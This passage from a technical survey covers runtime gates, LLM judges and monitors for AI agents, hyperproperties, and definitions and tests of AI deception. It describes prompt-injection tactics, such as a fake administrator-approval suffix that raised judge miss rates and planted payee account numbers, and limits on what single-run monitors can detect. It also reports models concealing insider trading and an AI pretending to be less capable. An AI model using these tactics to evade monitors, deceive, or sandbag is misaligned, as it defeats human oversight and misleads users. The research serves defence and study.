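For δ = 5% and 99 examples, k is 5. With fewer than 19 examples, k is 0, and the only threshold that meets the target blocks everything. If the target applies to a whole task of ten calls, the simplest version of the method divides it by ten, so it needs at least 199 examples.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. Ray used half of the attacker goals to set the threshold, which was too few for a target miss rate of 5%, so all 23 judges blocked everything. At a 10% target, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. These judges received only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation. On 60 tool calls that Ray wrote by hand, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the same target while blocking only 3% of legitimate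 calls.

The calculation also assumes that new violations resemble the examples, but an attacker can write ones that do not. Ray kept θ at 0.5 and appended a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, including Gemma, whose rate went from 23% to 80%. It fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only two Claude models among the 11, but the drop could be chance. The suffix does not affect the transfer cap, which does not depend on the text.

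A judge also needs the source of each instruction. Ray tested three models on pairs of cases that contained the same call and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 of 123 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest.

### Deciding which conditions need a judge

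Someone has to decide which conditions a program can check and which need a judge. Consider a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a program makes that decision anyway, it may accept every disclosure that mentions a conflict.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four language models to sort such conditions into those a program can check and those that need judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, GPT-4o classed 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classed 145. On the rules of a working AI agent, all four models erred towards "checkable". GPT-4o wrongly classed 71% of the conditions that needed judgement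 as checkable, and Claude Opus 29%. Language models also supplied most of the reference answers for the real rules, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Rhodes proposes testing the program instead of trusting the label. Someone writes the check the condition seems to call for, and the system accepts it only if it reads fields the agent cannot write, responds when their values change, and gives the same answer when the record is reworded. These tests reject most of the conditions that all four models wrongly classed as checkable, but they also leave fewer conditions for programs to handle.

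### How blocking changes what the agent does next

The error rates above come from fixed lists of actions, but an agent may try something else after a refusal. Ray constructs two agents that behave identically without a gate. Each takes two steps, its first action is a violation half the time, and the judge's score carries no information about which actions are violations. A gate that must never miss a violation therefore has to block the first action. After the refusal, agent A proposes something harmless, while agent B again proposes a violation half the time, so the gate has to block B's second action too. On average the gate blocks 0.5 permitted actions by A and 1.0 by B. Recordings of the agents without a gate could not reveal this difference.

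A gate can stop fewer permitted actions if it keeps a record of its refusals. In another of Ray's small models, a refused agent tries once more. The second attempt is a violation in 60% of cases if the first had a high risk score and in 2% if it had a low one, but the judge gives the second attempt the same score either way. With a 5% limit on harm, a gate that stores the first score stops an average of 0.55 permitted actions per task, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

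Ray also ran a real agent, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, through 949 AgentDojo episodes for each gate:

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, θ = 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, θ = 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented nearly all attacks by blocking most calls. In the office-work part of the benchmark, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate cut completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The drop for the lenient gate could be due to chance.

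In a rerun of 389 episodes, the lenient gate prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate. The strict gate prevented 34, and 5 others succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that refusals can push an agent into a different attack. Some of these cases are probably noise, since 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded against the agent without a gate in the first run and 38 in the second.

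### Rules in AgentSpec, Agent-C and VIGIL

Engineers usually write such rules in small special-purpose languages. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, uses rules with a trigger, a check and a response. Half of Ray's email rule could take this form:

```
trigger:   the agent proposes send_email
check:     the recipient is not on the approved list
response:  reject the call
```

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduce Agent-C, whose rules can refer to earlier calls and their results. One rule for a shop's customer service agent, slightly simplified, is:

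```
before( get_order_details(order_id),
        f: find_user_id_by_email(email),
        output(f) != "Error: user not found"
        and order_belongs_to(order_id) == output(f) )
```

The agent may look up an order only after it has identified a customer and only if the order belongs to that customer. The function `order_belongs_to` reads the shop's database, because the transcript may not contain the owner's name.

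Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record and uses a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to check whether any continuation still satisfies the rules. This is the test for a good prefix. If the solver finds no such continuation, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules:

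| Agent | Guard | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| | DynaGuard (a language model as judge) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

The method guarantees the 100% figures when the rules are right, so the number of tasks completed is more informative. In 17 further shop tasks, the customer tried to get something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of these tasks without a guard, while no model did so in any of them with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are 2025 models, and newer ones may break fewer rules unaided.

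Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, focus on rules that follow one item through several steps. Their main example is a driving system that finds moving objects in video from a car. One step estimates the camera's own motion, a later step uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background, and the estimate must pass a check in between:

```
prec( warpAffine with transform = x,
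      validate_output with target = x )
```

`prec` means the first action may occur only after the second, and the shared variable x requires both to concern the same item. In one run, the agent validated the final result but never the motion estimate M. Each call was allowed on its own, but VIGIL identifies the call that used M as the one to block.

Li and colleagues compared four systems on 152 recorded runs:

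| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (lists of permitted calls) | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

In the runs chosen for the comparison, violations depend on the order of steps, which suits VIGIL. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL and the judge did about equally well. The runs were recordings, so the comparison cannot show how agents would react to being blocked.

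In one missed violation, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original without the required check in between. VIGIL recorded one call to the script but nothing that happened inside it. This case does not satisfy the effect exclusivity that Moon and Varshney assume.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published instruction packages for agents. It raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed 34 of them. One package from NVIDIA set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job, so the agent kept using expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

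### Translating written policies into rules

Companies write their policies in English, and these have to be translated into rules that a machine can check. VIGIL uses a language model for this, and some of its false alarms came from translation errors. One policy restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and consider translation the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. The syntax was usually correct, so a syntax check would miss many of the errors. These results are for planning problems, and payment rules may be easier or harder to translate.

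Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) provide more direct evidence in *NOMOS*, where a language model extracted rules from the policies of a simulated airline and shop. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. The agent would have been stuck at the start of every conversation. Other rules referred to arguments that their tools do not have. A program that checks each rule against the tool descriptions repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop.

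This program cannot detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning, so Yu and colleagues also replay recorded conversations to find rules that would have stopped successful work. In a test domain, they found one that refused 96% of the calls to one tool in successful runs. With the remaining rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

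Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the Agent-C rules for the shop. With these rules, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same share as with human-written rules. Claude's rules included some unnecessary checks, but these did no harm on these tasks.

### The cost to legitimate tasks

Dantas and colleagues report that in one study on τ-bench, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. They call this loss the verifier tax. They rate the certainty of evidence with GRADE, a scheme from medical research, and give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating, "very low", which means they expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, and the verifier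 tax rests on one.

In Kamath and colleagues' results from the same family of tasks, Agent-C increased the number of completed tasks for every model in the shop, while DynaGuard cut it by more than half for Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. This is probably because DynaGuard's judge rejects many calls that the policy allows, whereas Agent-C rejects a call only if it breaks a written rule.

Even a correctly enforced rule can block legitimate work. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues' gate allows a payment only if the user has named the payee or the payee appears in the transaction history. The rule reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. It also stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker can also put an account number in a file, and the gate has no record that distinguishes it from a genuine one. Without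 any attack, the agent completed 70.8% of the tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still sent the attacker's payment to someone already in the transaction history, which the rule allows.

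## Purpose violations and deception that no single run shows

Some rules compare what an agent does in one situation with what it does in another, so Ray's theorem about gates does not cover them. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) study such a rule for a scheduling assistant in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. A user asks the assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share which calendar slots are free, but it must not reveal why any other slot is busy.

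The assistant reads the calendar, works out the free slots and offers one of them. Here are two of its runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason for the busy slot | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are permitted because both slots are free, and neither run contains a step that could be marked as the error. But if the assistant always behaves this way, a colleague who knows this can infer from an offer of 11 that the user has a confidential interview.

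### Hyperproperties and noninterference

A property, as defined so far, is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. Each set of runs represents a system, so a hyperproperty is in effect a set of acceptable systems. One example is the requirement that a service's mean response time over all its runs be at most one second. Whether a run with a three-second response is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are, so no property can express this requirement.

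The standard example from computer security is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982 for systems shared by users with different clearances. It requires that low-clearance users observe the same things whether or not every command by high-clearance users is deleted.

Strict noninterference would forbid the assistant any useful reply, because the list of free slots is itself private. Pandey and colleagues therefore let the policy specify which part of the private information may affect the reply:

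```
for all runs t and t' of the assistant:
    if    low(t) = low(t')  and  D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t'))
    then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t'))

low   the request and its declared purpose
hi    the private context (the full calendar)
D     the part of that context the purpose covers (free or busy)
obs   what the assistant sends out
α     the part of the message that matters for the policy
      (slots offered, any reason given, level of detail, recipient)
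```

Runs A and B violate this condition because they have the same request and the same free slots but different offers. Two finite runs are always enough to show a violation, and no further runs can repair it, so the pair is analogous to a bad prefix. Hyperproperties of this kind are called 2-safety properties.

Refinement also does not preserve every hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret only does things the original could do, yet it reveals the secret every time. A refinement proof like the one for PocketFlow would therefore not be enough for this requirement, though it would be enough for the purpose condition, because removing runs from a system cannot create a forbidden pair.

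### Why a monitor of single runs detects no violation

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor detects no violations of the purpose condition if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, meaning an alarm about an assistant that satisfies the condition.

1. Take any run t, and imagine an assistant whose only possible run is t.
2. The purpose condition can then only compare t with itself. The two disclosures are the same, so this assistant satisfies the condition.
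3. An alarm about t would be a false alarm, so the monitor must not raise one.
4. The monitor's verdict depends only on the run. It therefore raises no alarm when t comes from an assistant that does leak.
5. This holds for every run, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its verdict. Neither a more capable judge nor a fuller record of the run would help. A monitor with its own copy of the assistant could rerun it on an altered calendar, but it would then be comparing runs rather than judging a single one.

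An operator can avoid the theorem's limit by adopting a stricter rule, such as "always offer the earliest free slot". Run B violates that rule on its own, so an ordinary gate can enforce it. The purpose condition requires comparing runs only if the other rules leave the agent some freedom in what it discloses. The stricter rule removes that freedom, so the assistant can no longer choose a slot on good grounds, such as the user's travel time. An operator could also block every offer made after the assistant has read the reasons, but this would stop harmless offers too.

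### Nine judges and three agents

Pandey and colleagues classified six published guards for agents by what their designs record, without running them, and found that none compares two runs. They then gave the leaking runs to nine language models acting as judges, in ten versions of the scenario with three repetitions each. As a control, they also used runs in which the assistant offered the same slot in both situations.

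| Judge | Blocked a step, leaking runs | Blocked a step, control runs | Flagged the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Six others, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 30 each |

When the models judged one step at a time, they almost never objected. All nine did block an injected instruction to forward data to an outsider in all 30 cases, so they were not simply permissive. When they received both runs together, eight of the nine flagged every pair. But the last column counts only detections, so a judge that flagged every pair regardless of content would also score 30.

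A related failure can be detected without comparing runs. A user may consent to a limited amount of disclosure, and an agent may exceed the limit through a series of messages that are each acceptable alone. Qwen3-30B, working as a live agent on a calendar task, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked each action against the declared purpose, it still did so in 20. With a guard that added up everything disclosed so far, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of the 120 control runs. A limit on total disclosure is the same kind of rule as the transfer cap, so a counter is enough to enforce it. A Gemma 4 model never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

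Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed none of the classes of violation tested. It refused an injected instruction and stayed within a narrow permission in all 10 runs of each test, and the hidden reason did not affect its offers in 80 scheduling runs. At 95% confidence, finding no leaks in 80 runs is compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7%, and finding no violations in 10 runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%.

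The first analysis of the scheduling runs reported a leak because the program that compared the messages counted a difference in wording between the two conditions, although the assistant had offered the same slots in both. Any comparison of runs depends in this way on α, which people have to choose.

### What comparing runs repairs

Two copies of the assistant that run side by side on different calendars form a single transition system whose states are pairs. A pair with the same request and the same free slots but different offers is an error state, so checking the purpose condition again means checking whether an error state is reachable. Security researchers call this construction self-composition. Pandey and colleagues used it to search small hand-written models for the shortest pair of runs that violates the condition.

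An auditor can test a live agent by copying the calendar, changing only the reason for the busy slot and running the agent again. Waiting for suitable pairs of runs to occur in ordinary use is harder, because a monitor may have to store every run and compare each new one with all earlier ones, which makes its memory use and running time keep growing (*Monitoring Hyperproperties*, 2018).

Even a monitor that compares runs cannot detect violations of some hyperproperties. If a policy says that for every run, another run of a certain kind must exist, no finite set of observations proves a violation, because the missing run may still appear later. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) shows that a monitor can avoid this for some policies by constructing the missing runs itself. The purpose condition does not have this problem, because it only forbids certain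 pairs of runs.

An operator can also prevent the leak by having the assistant write its offer using only the list of free slots. This requires an extra run, and the assistant can no longer use the reasons for any legitimate purpose.

Comparing runs is less conclusive when an agent acts randomly. An assistant that chooses between offers of 10 and 11 by a coin flip leaks nothing, yet two of its runs can violate the condition as written. For a language model, which samples its replies at random, the condition should require that the probability of each offer not depend on the hidden reason. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples is enough to check this for every agent, because for any sample size, some leaking agent is almost indistinguishable from a safe one.

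Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 in 50% of runs when the user has an ordinary meeting and in 52% when the user has an interview. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 9,800 runs with each reason to detect this difference 80% of the time. A difference of 0.2 percentage points would need a hundred times as many. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) similarly concludes that what monitors for language models can detect generally depends on how much the runs differ, which parts of them the monitor receives and how many replays it can run, rather than on how capable the monitor is.

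### Between a leak and a deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a language model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically.

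An auditor could detect this by comparing summaries of two applications that differ only in nationality, as with the calendars. The comparison would not show whether the model planned to deceive the monitor or had only learned in training to use harsher words for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the training task was narrow, but they say that finding out would require further investigation.

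### Belief and intention defined by behaviour

Francis Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed a definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that does not refer to any internal variable. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to small games. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if three conditions hold:

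1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition explains belief and intention by what an agent would do if circumstances differed:

- An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ is false.
- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if some other policy would be at least as good for it were that outcome certain anyway.

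*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates intention with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

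These definitions use a structural causal game, a graph whose nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs. The arrows show which nodes influence which and what each agent observes. Since the game specifies how every node depends on the others, an analyst can change one node and compute what the agents would then do.

### A signalling game

In an example from Sahbane and colleagues, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only S observes its strength. S defends or retreats, and T observes this and decides whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise 0. S gets 2 if T does not attack, and it also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

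If S always defends and T attacks only when S retreats, neither can do better by changing its policy. An S that defends is strong nine times out of ten, so T does best not to attack it. A weak S gets 2 for defending but only 1 for retreating, because T attacks when S retreats.

Now suppose S is weak. It defends, and T leaves it alone.

T left S alone, as it would have if it had observed that S was strong. If T had observed that S was weak, it would have attacked. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong.

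**S's intention.** The alternative is an honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

```

average payoff of S
always defend                          0.9·3 + 0.1·2 = 2.9
honest, T attacks if S retreats        0.9·3 + 0.1·1 = 2.8
honest, T certain not to attack        0.9·3 + 0.1·3 = 3.0
```

Always defending is better for S than being honest only because it prevents T from attacking. If T were certain not to attack, S would do better by being honest, so S intentionally causes T not to attack.

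S believes that it is strong only if it would act differently after observing that it is weak. It defends in both cases, so it does not believe that it is strong.

All three conditions hold, so S deceives T. By the same test, S does not believe that it is weak either, although it has observed its weakness. Under this definition, an agent has beliefs only about facts that affect what it does.

If S is replaced with an agent that gets 1 for defending and nothing for anything else, the new agent also defends when it is weak, and T does not attack. The run is identical, but this agent would defend even if T were certain not to attack, so it does not deceive T. No error state within the run can separate the two agents, because they differ in what they would do in a situation that did not occur.

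Sahbane and colleagues built a shield on this definition. It checks each new policy in every possible situation during training and keeps the current honest policy if the new one is deceptive. With the shield, S learned to retreat when weak. An older method, which removes S's influence on T during training, also worked in this game. In a second game, where S could earn a reward only by informing T, S learned nothing with the older method. The shield requires an honest policy to start from, and checking every situation is feasible only in very small games.

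### Testing for intentions without knowing the payoffs

Nobody has a table of payoffs for a language model, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy if the outcome were certain. They prove that this agrees with the first version for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its environment changes, and switches policies only for a strictly higher payoff.

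In one trial of the test, GPT-4 was asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and it told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended the user to get emergency help. In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but kept steering when the user said "apple" instead.

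In another case the test gave a strange result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the text as instructions for an explosive until the user named it, or that the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than make the outcome certain.

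So the test depends on correctly identifying the agent's own causal model. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes an AI system that mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities. It wants its developer to deploy it, so it pretends to be less capable than it is. The evaluator already knows how capable it is and refuses to deploy it because of the false report. An observer who reasons from the real situation cannot explain the report as a means to deployment, since honesty would have worked better. The paper extends the framework so that each agent can have its own model of the game and of the other agents' models, but the observer still has to find out what the agent's model is.

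### Can a language model believe anything?

Smith and colleagues raise further difficulties for language models, including how to tell whether a behaviour depends on anyone's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An observer could learn more by checking whether the dog stops whining when the owner is visibly sceptical.

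With a language model, a change of this kind has to be made in the prompt, and the prompt can change several things at once. It may alter what the model takes to be true, start it playing a fictional character or give it a reason to mislead, and the output may be the same in all three cases. Smith and colleagues add that an observer can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because its goals, such as food and safety, are fairly certain. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. The researchers suggest that agents that use tools may be easier to study than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements.

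A more basic objection is that a system might act as if it believes something without believing it. Smith and colleagues answer with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict the system's behaviour. Some philosophers disagree and require an internal representation of the belief. A huge table that stored a language model's reply to every possible message would pass every behavioural test that the model passes, although it would contain nothing but those replies. This may not matter for a specification of unsafe conduct, since the table would mislead people just as effectively as the model.

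Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, speak instead of acceptance, which means acting as though a statement were true. Their version of the third condition is that the algorithm "does not operate as though φ is true" and would behave differently if φ were true. This excludes honest errors and hallucinations. Read literally, it also excludes a perfect bluffer, such as the weak S in the signalling game, which would defend just the same if it were strong.

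### Tests on models from 2026

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies counterfactual tests to Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both models have public weights, so Shkolnikov could measure how strongly each one favoured the true and the false answer before any sampling.

In the main scenario, taken from earlier research, a simulated trader receives a confidential tip about a merger, trades on it and then has to report whether it received non-public information. The manager does not know about the tip in one version but already knows in the other, where a lie cannot mislead. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know than when the manager knew, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The difference depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed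 questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

However, the models did not consistently pursue the goal in the prompt. Telling the trader to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, which an agent with that goal would avoid. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory. In another test, spelling out the deceptive tactic in the prompt raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only a goal and a motive. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiments do not identify the source of a deceptive aim, which could be the prompt or the training data.

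Sampling alone can also produce a lie. Shkolnikov gave the models a log that plainly answered a yes-or-no question. Even when a model favoured the true answer, the sampler sometimes chose the false one. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false. A single false report is therefore weak evidence that the model favoured the false answer.

Asking the agent afterwards does not settle the matter either. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no particular choice could exist yet. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. When the transcript already contained a secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. An agent asked for its reasons may likewise come up with them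 only then.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats deception as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false. It asks models whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts, and infers a hidden intention when a model makes more errors in one direction than in the other. Shkolnikov objects that such a pattern could come from limited ability, and that nothing in the task rewards the model for misleading anyone.

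*The Point of No Return* (2026) applies counterfactual measurement within a run. At successive points in a model's written reasoning, it estimates how likely the model is to go on to deceive. It covers five settings, such as a bluffing card game, where deception is advantageous but the model is not instructed to deceive. The probability often stays level for a long time and then jumps at a particular sentence. This jump resembles entering the unsafe region, except that it makes deception more likely but does not make harm certain.

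Other researchers leave intention out. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as a signal that systematically induces false beliefs and so changes the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. Showing that an effect is systematic still takes many runs. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, labels each run from its own record. An agent deceives if the record shows that it told the user something materially misleading about the task, its actions or their results. Honest uncertainty does not count, and neither does relying on a corrupted tool result that the model had no reason to suspect. Under this definition, the error occurs within a single run, when the agent sends the misleading report. A report that misleads because of an unlucky sample therefore receives the same label as one chosen to mislead the user.

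## State machines extracted from recurrent networks

Ward and colleagues define an agent's beliefs and intentions by what the agent would do in other circumstances. Theoretical computer scientists have defined a machine's state in a similar way since the 1950s. This definition of state suits recurrent neural networks, whose internal state is the hidden vector, a list of unlabeled numbers carried from each step to the next. Akintunde and colleagues removed this vector by unrolling the network. Other researchers replace it with a small state machine, in which a person can mark the error states.

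### Experiments on a sealed machine

In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of tests that feed it inputs and record its outputs, some other machine gives the same results but differs from the first on a longer test. For example, a sealed gate that refuses every payment in tests of up to 1,000 requests may refuse all payments, or it may count the requests and allow everything after the 1,000th.

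Testing can show whether two machines behave identically if the number of states in each has a known limit. If two machines with yes-or-no outputs have n and m states and behave differently, their outputs differ on some input sequence of at most n + m − 2 symbols. With two input symbols and at most 10 states each, trying 524,287 sequences is enough. With 40 states each, it takes about 6 × 10^23. A recurrent network that stores 100 hidden numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2^3200 states, a limit far too large to make this practical.

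### States defined by their futures

The experimenter can still say what a state is without opening the machine. Two histories lead to the same state if no continuation separates them:

```
x ~ y   if, for every continuation z,
        the machine accepts xz exactly when it accepts yz
```

*Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) presents theorems by Anil Nerode and John Myhill about which sets of sequences a finite-state machine can recognise. Two histories are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives two sequences in the set or two outside it. A finite-state machine can recognise the set exactly when this relation sorts all histories into finitely many classes, and those classes are the states of the smallest deterministic machine that does so.

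The rule "at most one payout" divides histories into three classes: no payouts, one payout, and two or more. These are the three states of the bank account's property machine. They follow from the definition and the verdicts alone, without a register or a balance.

Balanced brackets have infinitely many classes because each nesting depth is a separate state. For example, `))` completes `((` but not `(((`. Any finite machine must treat at least two depths as the same, so it misclassifies some strings.

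### Learning a machine by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the classes by asking a teacher two kinds of question. One is whether the set contains a given sequence. The other is whether a proposed machine is correct, and if it is not, the teacher must supply a sequence that the machine gets wrong.

The algorithm keeps a table whose rows are histories and whose columns are continuations, and it treats rows with equal entries as one state. For balanced brackets it begins with only the empty continuation. The empty string gets "yes", while `(`, `)` and `((` all get "no". The first machine therefore has two states and treats `)` like `(`, so it accepts `))`. When the teacher returns this string as a counterexample, the algorithm adds `)` as a column:

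| History | Accepted as it is | Accepted after adding `)` |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| `(` | no | yes |
| `)` | no | no |
| `((` | no | no |

The second machine has three states. It still puts `((` in the same state as `)`, which no continuation can balance, so it rejects `(())`. That string is the next counterexample, and adding the column `))` separates the two rows. Each later counterexample adds one more level of nesting. The algorithm ends with the smallest correct machine if the number of classes is finite, but balanced brackets have infinitely many classes, so for them it never ends.

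### A trained network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher in Angluin's algorithm. To answer whether a sequence is accepted, they ran the network on it. Answering whether a proposed state machine matches the network is much harder, because nobody can compare the two on every sequence.

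Their program therefore builds a second, rough machine from the hidden vectors. It divides the space of possible vectors into regions and treats each region as a state, starting with a single region that covers everything. It then steps through this machine and the proposed one in parallel. When they disagree on a sequence, it runs the network on that sequence to see which is wrong. If the proposed machine is wrong, the program returns the sequence to Angluin's algorithm as a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, it splits one in two. The extraction stops when the two machines agree, but as Weiss and colleagues point out, both may still differ from the network.

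The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on languages defined by small random state machines, and in 36 of 54 experiments the method recovered the language exactly. A 1996 method, which divides the range of each hidden value into equal intervals, did not finish on such networks within 1,000 seconds, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

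No finite machine is exact for the bracket networks. Weiss and colleagues trained two of them on about 44,600 strings of letters and brackets, nested up to 11 deep, until they classified every training string correctly. The counterexamples for one network began with `))`, `(())` and `((()))`, as in the example above. After 400 seconds, the extracted machines were right up to depth 8 and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the program looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the machines were right only up to depths 2 and 3.

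One counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted despite having scored perfectly in training. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly but accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. The program could not extract a useful machine from this network. The one it proposed had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Extraction is therefore least reliable for networks with irregular errors, although the counterexamples found during extraction can reveal those errors.

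### Checking an error state on the extracted machine

Suppose a program can store only eight open brackets, so the specification forbids the network from accepting any string nested more than eight deep. An engineer can run the extracted machine together with a machine that checks this rule, as with the bank account. The error states are the pairs of states, one from each machine, in which the extracted machine accepts a string that breaks the rule.

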